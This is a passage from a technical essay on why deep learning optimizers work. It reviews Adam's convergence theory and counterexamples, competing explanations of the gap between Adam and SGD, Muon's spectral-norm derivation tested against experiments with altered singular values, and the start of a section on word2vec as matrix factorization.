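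$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The closer a $\beta$ is to 1, the longer the average remembers old gradients.

Suppose the first two gradients for some parameter are 4 and $-2$. At the first step, $\hat m_1 = 4$ and $\hat v_1 = 16$, so the parameter falls by $0.001 \times 4/4 = 0.001$. It would have fallen by the same amount if the gradient had been 0.04. At the second step, $m_2 = 0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.16$, which the correction turns into 0.84, and $\hat v_2$ is about 10. The parameter falls by another $0.001 \times 0.84/3.16 \approx 0.00027$. The second step is shorter because the two gradients had opposite signs. Kingma and Ba call $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat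 v_t}$ a signal-to-noise ratio. It is close to 1 or $-1$ when recent gradients are similar and close to 0 when they cancel out, and multiplying every gradient by ten doesn't change it.

### The theorem and its error

Kingma and Ba's proof treats training as a game in which the optimizer picks parameters $\theta_t$ at each step and then learns the loss function $f_t$ for that step. In practice, $f_t$ would be the loss on one batch. Regret measures how much worse the optimizer does than the best fixed choice $\theta^*$:

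$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(\theta_t) - f_t(\theta^*)\big].$$

The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, the gradients are bounded and the parameters stay within a bounded region. It also requires $\alpha$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and $\beta_1$ to decay over time. It states that, under these conditions, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step falls to zero.

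*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first appeared in 2018) found that Adam's convergence proof falsely assumed that a parameter's effective learning rate, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never rises. That is true of SGD and of AdaGrad, which accumulates every past squared gradient. But Adam's $v_t$ falls again after a large gradient, so its effective learning rate can rise.

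Reddi and colleagues built a simple problem in which this does serious harm. Its one parameter, $x$, must stay between $-1$ and 1. The loss is $Cx$ at every third step and $-x$ at the others, with $C$ above 2. The losses over three steps add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best choice is $x = -1$. Suppose $C = 3$, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2) = 0.1$. After a few steps, $v$ settles into a repeating cycle.

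| Loss | Gradient | $v$ | Change in $x$ with Adam | Change in $x$ with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 3 | 8.21 | $-1.05\alpha$ | $-3\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | $-1$ | 1.72 | $+0.76\alpha$ | $+\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | $-1$ | 1.07 | $+0.97\alpha$ | $+\alpha$ |
| Whole cycle | | | $+0.68\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ |

Adam divides the one informative gradient by nearly its own size, so that gradient moves $x$ about as far as each misleading one does. There are two misleading gradients for every informative one, so Adam drifts to $x = 1$, the worst point available.

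$\beta_2 = 0.1$ is an unrealistic setting, but Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the defaults, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. For settings with a longer memory, they made the informative gradient rarer and larger. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Adam went to the wrong end when the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and $-10$ the rest of the time.

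Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, showed that for every setting of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the three-step cycle can make Adam end up at the wrong point if $C$ is close enough to 2. But their formulas imply that at the default settings this happens only if $C$ exceeds 2 by less than about 0.00005, and the error then adds less than 0.00004 to the loss per step. If $C = 3$, Adam with default settings goes to $-1$, the correct point.

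### Why practice hardly changed

Reddi and colleagues also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. The effective learning rate then never rises, and they proved that the average regret does go to zero. In their tests, AMSGrad had lower training and test loss than Adam on handwritten digits with logistic regression and on CIFAR-10 with a small image network. But Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still appears to be more widely used, and note that the developers of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 chose AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The rule that gives AMSGrad its guarantee also has a drawback, because one unusually large gradient permanently shortens a parameter's steps.

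Engineers could ignore the counterexample mainly, it seems, because they tune Adam's settings to a given problem, whereas Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings first and then built a problem to defeat them. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that, once the problem is fixed, Adam gets close to points where the overall gradient is zero if $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. How close depends on how noisy the gradients are. If every batch's gradient is zero wherever the overall gradient is, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its data, Adam converges to such points exactly. The result doesn't require convex losses or bounded gradients. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) shows that Reddi's problem satisfies the result's assumptions,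 so the result covers the counterexample too.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. When $\beta_2$ was large, Adam did well with almost any $\beta_1$. When both were small, the error was about 70 times higher on an artificial worst-case problem, but only 1.4 times higher on real images (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10).

Even a correct convergence theorem doesn't explain why Adam beats plain gradient descent. SGD has convergence theorems too, but it isn't good at training transformers. An explanation has to show why Adam gets so much further with the same amount of data.

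### Natural gradients

Kingma and Ba suggested one explanation themselves. Ordinary gradient descent measures the length of a step by how far the parameters move. Natural gradient descent measures it by how much the model's predicted probabilities change, and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

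where the labels $y$ come from the model's own predictions. Kingma and Ba noted that $\hat v_t$ approximates the diagonal of this matrix, so Adam might work because it is a cheap version of natural gradient descent.

The approximation is poor in several ways. Adam ignores the off-diagonal entries, takes a square root that the theory doesn't call for, and uses the true labels instead of labels drawn from the model, which gives what researchers call the empirical Fisher matrix. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (Paka-Hegde, 2026) describes a 2019 result by Kunstner, Balles and Hennig that the empirical Fisher can badly distort the direction of the step when the model is far from its optimum.

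Paka-Hegde also ran Adam and natural gradient descent on four small problems. On three regression problems, natural gradient descent converged in 17 to 44 steps, while Adam needed about 600, about 1,000 and more than 2,000. On the fourth, a neural network with 692 parameters, natural gradient descent oscillated and Adam reached the lowest training loss of any method. If Adam worked by imitating natural gradient descent, the two should succeed and fail on the same problems.

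The paper's other evidence, a measure of how far Adam's direction strays from the natural gradient, is weaker. The measure rose to about 1,000 in the neural network, but its lowest possible value, $1/\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g}$, rises as the gradient $g$ shrinks, so the measure would go up in any successful run. The comparison of results is still enough to make the natural gradient look like a loose analogy, at least on small problems.

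### Noisy gradients

In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed that Adam works better than SGD when gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. They found such noise in the gradients of BERT, a transformer trained on text, while the noise in an image network was close to Gaussian. SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so a single extreme batch can move the model's weights much too far. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which limits how far such a batch can move them. This explanation fitted the earlier observation that Adam's advantage was clearest on text.

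In 2023, Kunstner and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed noise explains the gap between Adam and SGD by computing each gradient on the entire training set, which removes the noise. According to Srećković and colleagues, the gap remained and even grew as the noise vanished. So heavy-tailed noise can't be the main cause, though it might still make SGD worse in some cases. In theory, it is still an open question whether AdamW is effective under heavy-tailed noise at all (*Open Problem*, 2026).

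### Signs, rare words and uneven curvature

If recent gradients for a parameter mostly agree, Adam moves it by about $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, however large or small the gradient is. Sign descent also takes steps of a fixed size, using only the sign of each gradient entry. Lukas Balles and Philipp Hennig drew the connection in 2018. Kunstner and colleagues then found that sign descent with momentum behaved much like Adam when there was no noise, so the sign-like steps proposed to explain Adam's advantage could reproduce its results with little else.

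Srećković and colleagues also trained a language model with large batches, combining the direction of one optimizer's step with the length of the other's. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, and the reverse combination performed about as well as SGD. Direction must therefore matter more than length, which supports the sign account. But that account mostly describes what Adam does and doesn't explain why ignoring the sizes of the gradients should give a good direction.

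Rare words might explain why Adam beats plain gradient descent. A word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens contributes very little to the average gradient over a batch, so SGD barely changes the parameters that only this word affects, while sign descent moves them as far as any others. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues showed that SGD lowered the loss on rare words much more slowly than Adam did. They found a similar gap on images when a few classes were common and most were rare, and it disappeared when they balanced the classes. Kingma and Ba's original tests had already provided some evidence for this. On word counts from film reviews, Adam matched AdaGrad, and both did far better than SGD.

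Another possible reason is uneven curvature. SGD must take steps short enough for the parameters with the steepest curvature, which slows its progress on the flatter ones. In 2024, Yushun Zhang and others reported that the Hessian varies much more between blocks of parameters in transformers than in convolutional networks. Adam had a large advantage over SGD where the blocks differed and almost none where they were similar. They argued that the Hessian at the start of training could predict whether SGD would do well.

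Both accounts explain facts that were already known. Neither gives an obvious reason for the gap to disappear when only the batch size changes.

### SGD with small batches

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD works well. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences, tuning the learning rate and momentum. Adam did about equally well at every batch size. SGD nearly matched it with batches of 64 and fell further behind as the batches grew. In longer runs, SGD beat Adam on a 410-million-parameter model with batches of 8 and on a 1-billion-parameter model with batches of 16.

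The evidence that SGD can match Adam is stronger than the evidence that SGD can beat Adam, because Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's decay setting $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), which tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, argues that Adam's decay settings need adjusting when batches are small. It also argues that earlier comparisons used batches too large for SGD.

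These results are hard to reconcile with any of the explanations so far. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, so if Adam won by handling noise better, its advantage should have grown as batches shrank. Rare words were just as rare in small batches, so if they caused the gap, it should have remained. But when Srećković and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency, large-batch SGD did worse than Adam on all ten and much worse on the rarest, while small-batch SGD did not do especially badly on rare tokens. They also tested the curvature explanation on artificial problems that had the same curvatures overall but arranged them differently across blocks. The gap was wider when the blocks differed, but Adam gained from larger batches even when the blocks were alike.

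Srećković and colleagues traced the effect of batch size to a property of sign descent. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is $g$ and each example adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a batch of $B$ examples, the average sign of the measured gradient is

$$\text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\,\frac{g}{\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. If $g = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this average is 0.008 for a batch of 1, 0.08 for a batch of 100 and 0.68 for a batch of 10,000. Larger batches make the sign more reliable, so each step makes more progress. SGD's average step is proportional to $g$ whatever the batch size. With a fixed amount of data, making the batch 100 times larger leaves a hundredth of the steps, and SGD gets nothing in return unless someone can raise its learning rate.

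In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) found out what stops people from raising SGD's learning rate. In a 130-million-parameter model trained with large batches, Adam's effective learning rates were 100 to 10,000 times higher than SGD's, and SGD's parameters ended up about 50 times closer to their starting values than Adam's did. SGD diverged at higher learning rates because the gradients of whole layers sometimes spiked and because the gradients for different tokens in the output layer had very different sizes. Glentis and colleagues capped the gradients in both cases and could then use learning rates in the hundreds instead of 0.5. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with batches of a million tokens, this cut SGD's disadvantage in validation loss from more than 50 percent to about 2.3 percent.

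That is a strong replacement test, because SGD recovered most of Adam's advantage without a running average of squared gradients. The result doesn't contradict the swap test, because capping the gradients of particular layers and tokens shrinks some parts of the step more than others, which changes the step's direction as well as its length.

### Four kinds of data

Most of these studies used text and transformers, so they couldn't separate the effects of the data from those of the network. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared the two optimizers on English text, photographs, human DNA and drug-like molecules, training both a transformer and another type of network on each. They tuned the learning rate and momentum together for every batch size, and kept Adam's $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal so that both optimizers had the same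 number of settings to tune. They compared final training losses, so the results cover optimization and not how well the networks handle new data.

The DNA experiment was the clearest test of the rare-word account. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict one DNA letter at a time. Its vocabulary consisted of the four letters, which are about equally common, and a symbol for unread positions. SGD still finished with a loss about 11 percent higher than Adam's. On the molecules, where the network predicts a number and so has no rare classes, SGD's error was about 20 percent higher.

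Rare classes weren't always enough to produce a gap, either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on images with unbalanced classes and got a gap of 0.183 in training loss. When they modernised the network and capped the size of the gradient, the gap shrank to 0.012. Rare words are therefore one cause of the gap, and they probably explain part of SGD's trouble with large batches of text.

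Other researchers had attributed Adam's advantage to softmax attention, the mechanism that transformers use to weigh one token against another. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with gated convolutions, which combine nearby tokens using fixed filters. SGD's final loss on text was about 8 percent higher than Adam's with attention and about 10 percent higher without it.

Zhang and colleagues also found where in the language model Adam helped most. Using Adam only for the output layer and SGD for everything else closed 69 percent of the gap. Using it only for the layer that turns tokens into vectors closed 33 percent. Using it for both, and for the normalization layers, brought the loss to less than 1 percent above that of Adam used throughout. This fits the idea that a transformer's parts need different step sizes. But a transformer trained on photographs also has dissimilar parts, and SGD reached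 a loss about 12 percent lower than Adam's on it, so dissimilar parts are not enough to make Adam better. This result is less of a problem for the curvature account, which depends on how the Hessian differs between blocks, not just on whether the network has different kinds of layer.

Small design choices could reverse the result on the same photographs. Zhang and colleagues changed ResNet50, a residual network, step by step towards ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

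| Network | Training loss with Adam | Training loss with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 |
| Also a smoother nonlinearity (GeLU) | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| Also convolutions that treat each channel separately | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

Each change moved the advantage towards Adam, but none accounts for the whole shift. The length of training also mattered. SGD eventually reached almost the same near-zero loss as Adam when a language model trained for 80 passes over a small set of stories, but it stayed behind when the model saw a billion tokens only once.

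### The crossover batch size

For every kind of data, larger batches moved the advantage from SGD towards Adam. In most cases, SGD did better below some crossover batch size and Adam did better above it. The crossover came at much larger batches for photographs than for text, which helps explain why SGD did so well in the years when most researchers worked on images. The two cases without a crossover were the transformer trained on DNA, which did better with Adam even with a batch of one, and ResNet50, which did better with SGD even with batches of 65,536.

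Zhang and colleagues derived this pattern from known upper bounds on the error of two simpler methods, sign descent as a stand-in for Adam and SGD with steps of fixed length as a stand-in for SGD. Each bound has a term that shrinks as the batch grows and another that increases in proportion to the batch. The shrinking term is always larger for sign descent, which puts it at a disadvantage with small batches. Whether it recovers with large ones depends on the increasing term, which is smaller for sign descent when

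$$\frac{L_\infty^{3/4}}{d^{1/4}} < L_2^{3/4}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r = \frac{L_\infty}{L_2} < d^{1/3}.$$

In a simple bowl-shaped loss with a separate curvature for each parameter, $L_2$ is the largest curvature and $L_\infty$ is the sum of the curvatures. If $r$ is above $d^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, SGD has a smaller bound than sign descent at every batch size. If $r$ is below $d^{1/3}$, sign descent has the smaller bound, either at every batch size or only above a certain one.

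With 1,000 parameters, for example, $d^{1/3}$ is 10. If every curvature equals 1, then $r = 1{,}000$ and SGD always has the smaller bound. If one curvature is 1 and all the others are 0.001, then $r$ is about 2 and sign descent has the smaller bound once the batches are large enough. Uneven curvature therefore still matters in this model, and so does gradient noise, which helps determine the batch size at which sign descent overtakes SGD. Sign descent also remains the description of what Adam is doing.

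The model is a reasonable way of combining these accounts, but the experiments have tested it only weakly. It is consistent with Adam winning at every batch size, SGD winning at every batch size, or SGD losing its lead as batches grow. It rules out only a switch from Adam to SGD as batches grow. Zhang and colleagues assigned the DNA transformer and ResNet50 to their cases by looking at which optimizer had won, and earlier studies had already found that small batches favour SGD in language models. A stricter test would be to estimate $r$ and the gradient noise in a new network, calculate the crossover batch size, and only then train the network with both optimizers.

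## Does the geometric derivation of Muon explain its results?

Muon is an optimizer for a neural network's weight matrices. Unlike Adam, which treats a matrix as a long list of separate numbers, Muon uses the matrix structure. Keller Jordan and colleagues released it in late 2024, and within a year developers were training some of the largest language models with it. *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (Su, 2025) describes a 16-billion-parameter model on which Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the computation. The usual explanation, a geometric one, is that Muon takes the steepest step downhill when the size of a step is measured in a way that suits matrices. The mathematics is correct, but recent experiments suggest that the exact geometry contributes little to Muon's results.

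### What Muon does to a gradient

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the amounts for a particular set of perpendicular directions, which the matrix sends to directions that are also perpendicular. Take the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns the vector $(1, 1)$ into $(10, 10)$ and $(1, -1)$ into $(0.1, -0.1)$, so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. We can write any matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $V$ contains the input directions, $U$ contains the output directions, and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values.

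SGD subtracts a multiple of $G$ from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, it changes the layer's response to $(1, 1)$ by a tenth of that vector's length, and its response to $(1, -1)$ by a thousandth. Muon sets both singular values to 1, so it subtracts a multiple of $UV^\top$, which here is the identity matrix. With a learning rate of 0.1, both responses change by a tenth. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, subtracts a multiple of a matrix of ones. That matrix turns $(1, -1)$ into zero, so the layer's response to $(1, -1)$ doesn't change.

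In practice, Muon uses a running average of the gradients, and AdamW trains the input and output layers. Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses a shortcut, Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then uses matrix multiplications to apply the polynomial $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ five times to every singular value $s$. In the example, both singular values end up at about 0.70. Muon's developers found that values from about 0.7 to 1.3 did no harm, which was an early sign that the singular values didn't need to be exactly equal.

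### The steepest step

The derivation comes from Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta W$, the loss changes by about $\langle G, \Delta W\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. An optimizer can choose $\Delta W$ to minimise

$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2,$$

where the second term penalises large steps. The answer depends on the norm, which is the measure of size. The Frobenius norm gives the direction of SGD, and the size of the largest entry gives sign descent. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, gives a multiple of $-UV^\top$.

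To see why, write $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the output and input directions that belong to the singular value $\sigma_i$. For any matrix $T$,

$$\langle G, T\rangle = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^\top T v_i.$$

If $T$ has a spectral norm of 1, it can't make any $v_i$ longer than 1, so each term is at most $\sigma_i$. Setting $T = UV^\top$ makes every term equal to its maximum.

For the gradient above, Muon's step has $\langle G, T\rangle = 10.1$, barely more than the 10.001 for SGD's step scaled to the same spectral norm. But a matrix in a small language model might have 768 singular values. If one were 10 and the other 767 were 0.1, Muon's step would have 86.7 and SGD's would have 10.8.

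Bernstein and Newhouse also gave a reason for choosing the spectral norm. For a linear model with squared loss and inputs of a standard length, they proved that

$$L(W + \Delta W) \le L(W) + \langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{2\,d_{\text{out}}}\lVert \Delta W\rVert_{\text{spectral}}^2,$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. A spectral step makes the right-hand side as small as possible. However, the inequality also holds with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and then the best step is SGD's. The case for the spectral norm is therefore that it gives a tighter bound, in a model much simpler than a neural network.

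### Which came first

Bernstein and Newhouse posted their paper in September 2024, and Jordan announced Muon in October. The paper was about Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 that other researchers had justified as an approximation to methods based on the Hessian. Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Shampoo's update reduces to $-UV^\top$ if it keeps no record of earlier gradients, and in an appendix they recommended Newton–Schulz iteration as one way to compute this. They sent the paper to Jordan, and both became coauthors of Muon.

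The derivation therefore came after Shampoo but before Muon, so Muon's success counts partly as a confirmed prediction. The prediction wasn't very risky, because Bernstein and Newhouse wrote only that better norms could improve the speed and scalability of training, and Shampoo had already won part of a 2024 competition between training algorithms. In 2022 another group had computed $UV^\top$ exactly and applied momentum afterwards, but well-tuned SGD beat their method. Jordan applied momentum first and found that this worked better. The derivation leaves out momentum, so it doesn't explain why the order matters. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) point out in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that, with momentum, these optimizers are no longer strictly steepest descent.

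### Scrambling the singular values

If Muon works because its step is the steepest one, changing the step's singular values should make Muon worse. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) tested this with optimizers that keep $U$ and $V$ but treat the singular values differently. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 118 million tokens, trying 8 to 10 learning rates for each optimizer.

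One of these optimizers, Freon, uses the update $(GG^\top)^{-c}G$, which turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma^{1-2c}$. Setting $c = 0$ gives SGD and $c = 1/2$ gives Muon. With $c = 2/3$, the values 10 and 0.1 become 0.46 and 2.15, so the weaker direction gets the larger step. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that this update can't be steepest descent under any norm that depends only on singular values. Swapping 0.46 and 2.15 would lower the loss faster without changing the step's size under any such norm.

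Freon nevertheless matched Muon closely with $c$ at about 2/3. When Shumaylov and colleagues measured how much single steps lowered GPT-2's loss, the best exponents mostly fell between 1/2 and 1, though they varied widely from batch to batch. Almost every version with $c$ above zero performed similarly, as long as it shrank the large singular values enough.

Kaon, the random control, replaces the singular values with noise, at first by drawing random numbers and later, for speed, by applying the chaotic formula $s \leftarrow 4.1\,s(1-s^2)^2$ five times. It closely matched Muon on GPT-2 and, in results averaged over three runs, on NanoGPT, a standard small-scale test of training speed. A third optimizer, TruncatedSGD, removes the largest singular values and leaves the others unchanged. It did better than SGD but not as well as Muon, so large singular values explain only part of why SGD does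 worse than Muon.

Kaon keeps more of the derivation than its description suggests. It uses the gradient's own directions, and its noise is never negative, so no part of the step points uphill on the current batch. The chaotic formula can't produce a value above about 1.17, and the program divides the result by 1.175, so the spectral norm of the step stays below 1, within the derivation's limit. Kaon departs from the derivation only in not using $UV^\top$, which the derivation gives as the best step within that limit. Kaon's results are therefore strong evidence that the singular values don't need to be equal, but they don't test whether an optimizer should limit the largest one.

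### Other norms

*Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (Kravatskiy, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2025) kept the steepest-descent framework and changed the norm. Its optimizer, Neon, uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and its step follows only the gradient's strongest direction. Existing theorems guarantee that Neon and Muon converge at the same rate, but Neon did much worse. This counts against those theorems as an explanation of Muon's results, but less against Bernstein and Newhouse's argument, because the nuclear norm would give a looser bound than the spectral norm.

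Their other optimizers did much better. F-Muon averages Muon's step with an SGD step of fixed length, which is steepest descent under a quite different norm. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.02 percent accuracy, compared with Muon's 94.01. On a language model with about 345 million parameters, its loss was 2.9215, compared with Muon's 2.9198. They also gave Muon's step a weight of 1.1 and SGD's a weight of −0.1, which doesn't correspond to any norm. That combination had a loss of 3.2818 on NanoGPT, compared with Muon's 3.279.

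The table shows what each optimizer would do to the gradient in the example, ignoring the overall size of the step.

| Optimizer | 10 and 0.1 become | Results compared with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 10 and 0.1 | Worse |
| TruncatedSGD | 0 and 0.1 | Worse, but better than SGD |
| Neon | 1 and 0 | Much worse |
| F-Muon | 1 and 0.5 | About equal |
| Freon, $c = 2/3$ | 0.46 and 2.15 | About equal |
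| Kaon | Noise between 0 and 1 | About equal |

The successful optimizers all limit how far they move along the strongest directions and still move a fair distance along many weaker ones. Muon does this, but so do many updates that aren't steepest descent under any norm.

Su reached a milder conclusion from theory. His model assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, so the loss added by curvature depends only on how far a step moves the layer's output. If this added loss grows as the square of the distance, SGD's step is best. If it grows faster, the best step brings the gradient's singular values closer together but keeps their order. In GPT-2, Su found that the added loss grew as the square for short distances and typically as a power of about 2.2 for longer ones. Making the singular values fully equal is best only if the added loss jumps abruptly from small to large. So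 on this account, Muon is right to bring the singular values closer together but brings them too close. Freon doesn't fit the account well, since it reverses their order without performing any worse.

### The step-size account

Shumaylov and colleagues proposed that Muon does well because a fixed learning rate suits it. They wrote the change in the loss from one step as

$$-\Phi\left(\gamma - \frac{\alpha\lambda}{2}\right)\alpha\lambda,$$

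where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the curvature along the step. The alignment $\gamma$ measures how well progress on the batch carries over to the full loss, and the descent potential $\Phi$ measures how far the loss could fall in the chosen direction. The best step size is $\gamma/\lambda$, which lowers the loss by $\frac{1}{2}\Phi\gamma^2$.

They then studied a simple regression problem in which they could compute the best step size at each step. With those step sizes, plain gradient descent beat Muon's kind of update. But the best step size for gradient descent varied too much from one step to the next to be usable in practice, while the best one for Muon's update stayed almost constant.

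The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence that equal singular values are unnecessary. Shumaylov and colleagues found that the regression problem describes GPT-2 poorly. They also admit that their framework lacks predictive power, because they can measure $\Phi$ and $\gamma$ reliably only after the fact. Their attempts to adjust Freon's exponent during training failed. Their neural-network experiments all used small language models, and the GPT-2 runs had batches of only eight sequences.

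Muon's advantage may also be smaller than the early results suggested. Shumaylov and colleagues cite two 2025 benchmark studies, by Wen and others and by Semenov and others, as finding that the gains from Muon and similar optimizers shrink when people tune the competing optimizers properly. The gains also depend heavily on batch size. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, add that many comparisons include other changes, such as weight decay or extra normalization in the attention layers. If so, some of the improvement credited to Muon's geometry comes from those changes rather than from its update.

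### Building on the spectral norm

The spectral norm has still been a productive idea. Chen and colleagues proved that Muon with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ minimises the loss under the constraint that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most $1/\lambda$. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed an optimizer that holds the spectral norms of both the weights and the updates at fixed values. They report that it consistently beat AdamW and Muon, including on models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its best learning rate also stayed stable as they widened the network, while Muon's drifted.

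Other improvements are more modest. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) describes variants of Muon that reach a low loss over a much wider range of learning rates. The machine learning library PyTorch now includes Muon. It has an option to scale Muon's steps by a rule that Bernstein derived from the spectral norm, but the default follows Jordan's original code.

Xie's results are the best evidence for the spectral account, because they come from a new method designed from the theory and tested on much larger models than Kaon was. But they mainly support controlling the largest singular value. Kaon would also satisfy Chen's limit on the weights if it used the same weight decay, since the proof only requires each step to have a spectral norm of at most 1.

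### Two accounts from later in 2026

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, July 2026) compares Muon's updates to skip connections and argues that adding a matrix like $UV^\top$ to the weights similarly preserves information for later layers. In a test with two linear layers, SGD brought the first layer closer to its target than Muon did, but the second layer then needed 13,436 steps to finish after SGD and 13,321 after Muon, less than 1 percent fewer. When both layers trained together, using Muon for the first layer reduced the number of steps by about 12 percent.

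Huang argues that a phenomenon can have several valid explanations, and that a new one is valuable if it suggests new methods. That is reasonable when the explanations concern different causes or levels of detail. But Kaon doesn't add anything like $UV^\top$ to the weights, so if preserving information in this way were the main reason for Muon's success, Kaon should have done worse.

*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) showed that Muon's code can behave differently from the idealised method that theorists study. The code adds a constant, $10^{-7}$, to the gradient's Frobenius norm before dividing the gradient by it. When the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the division no longer brings it up to a standard size, and five rounds of the polynomial multiply every singular value by about 485. Muon's step then points in nearly the same direction as SGD's.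 Wu and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, Muon as implemented settles on the same solution as gradient descent. The idealised method, which uses exact singular values, would settle on the solution that the spectral norm favours.

The theorem probably matters little for language models, whose loss never gets close to zero. The proof for the usual logistic loss also requires a learning rate below about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ with Muon's default settings, including momentum, and training examples of length 1, while Shumaylov's NanoGPT runs used 0.02. Still, the theorem shows that a result proved for exact Muon may not hold for the program people run.

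### Correct, useful and still the wrong explanation

Bernstein and Newhouse's theorem identifies the step that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, for a given spectral norm. The Kaon experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. The explanation of Muon adds the claim that training goes well because the step is the best one by this measure, which isn't part of the theorem.

The derivation could lead people to a good optimizer even if that claim is false. Many treatments of the singular values work about equally well, including the one that gives $UV^\top$, so a theory only had to lead to one of them. The norm is also a free choice of the kind Worrall warned about. With other norms, the same framework yields SGD, sign descent and Neon, and only experiments showed that Neon was a poor choice.

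This also limits how much Muon's success can support the explanation, because the likelihood ratio depends on how probable that success would have been if exact steepness didn't matter. Kaon's results suggest it would have been quite probable, at least in small models. Running Kaon at the sizes where Xie and colleagues tested their optimizer would show whether this also holds in larger models.

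## Which derivations made predictions that came true?

Some derivations have held up better than Muon's. A guess about which part of layer normalization mattered led to RMSNorm, and the Bayesian derivation of dropout gave a reason to drop the same units throughout a sequence. The larger successes concern word vectors, Adam's learning rate and the path gradient descent takes during training. In each of these cases, theorists already knew part of what they derived, so only the rest counts as a prediction.

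### Word2vec and word counts

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns a vector for every word in a large body of text. Related words get similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors can complete analogies, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require this. For example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen.

The program gives each word a vector $w$ for when it is the word being studied and a vector $c$ for when it is a neighbour. For every real pair of neighbouring words, it creates $k$ fake pairs by drawing random neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot c})$ is high for real pairs and low for fake ones. If a pair occurs $a$ times as real and $b$ times as fake, the best value of this expression is $a/(a+b)$, so the best value of $w \cdot c$ is $\log(a/b)$.

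In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this implies. Writing $\#$ for the number of occurrences and $|D|$ for the total number of real pairs, the expected number of fakes is $b = k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$, and so

$$w \cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k.$$

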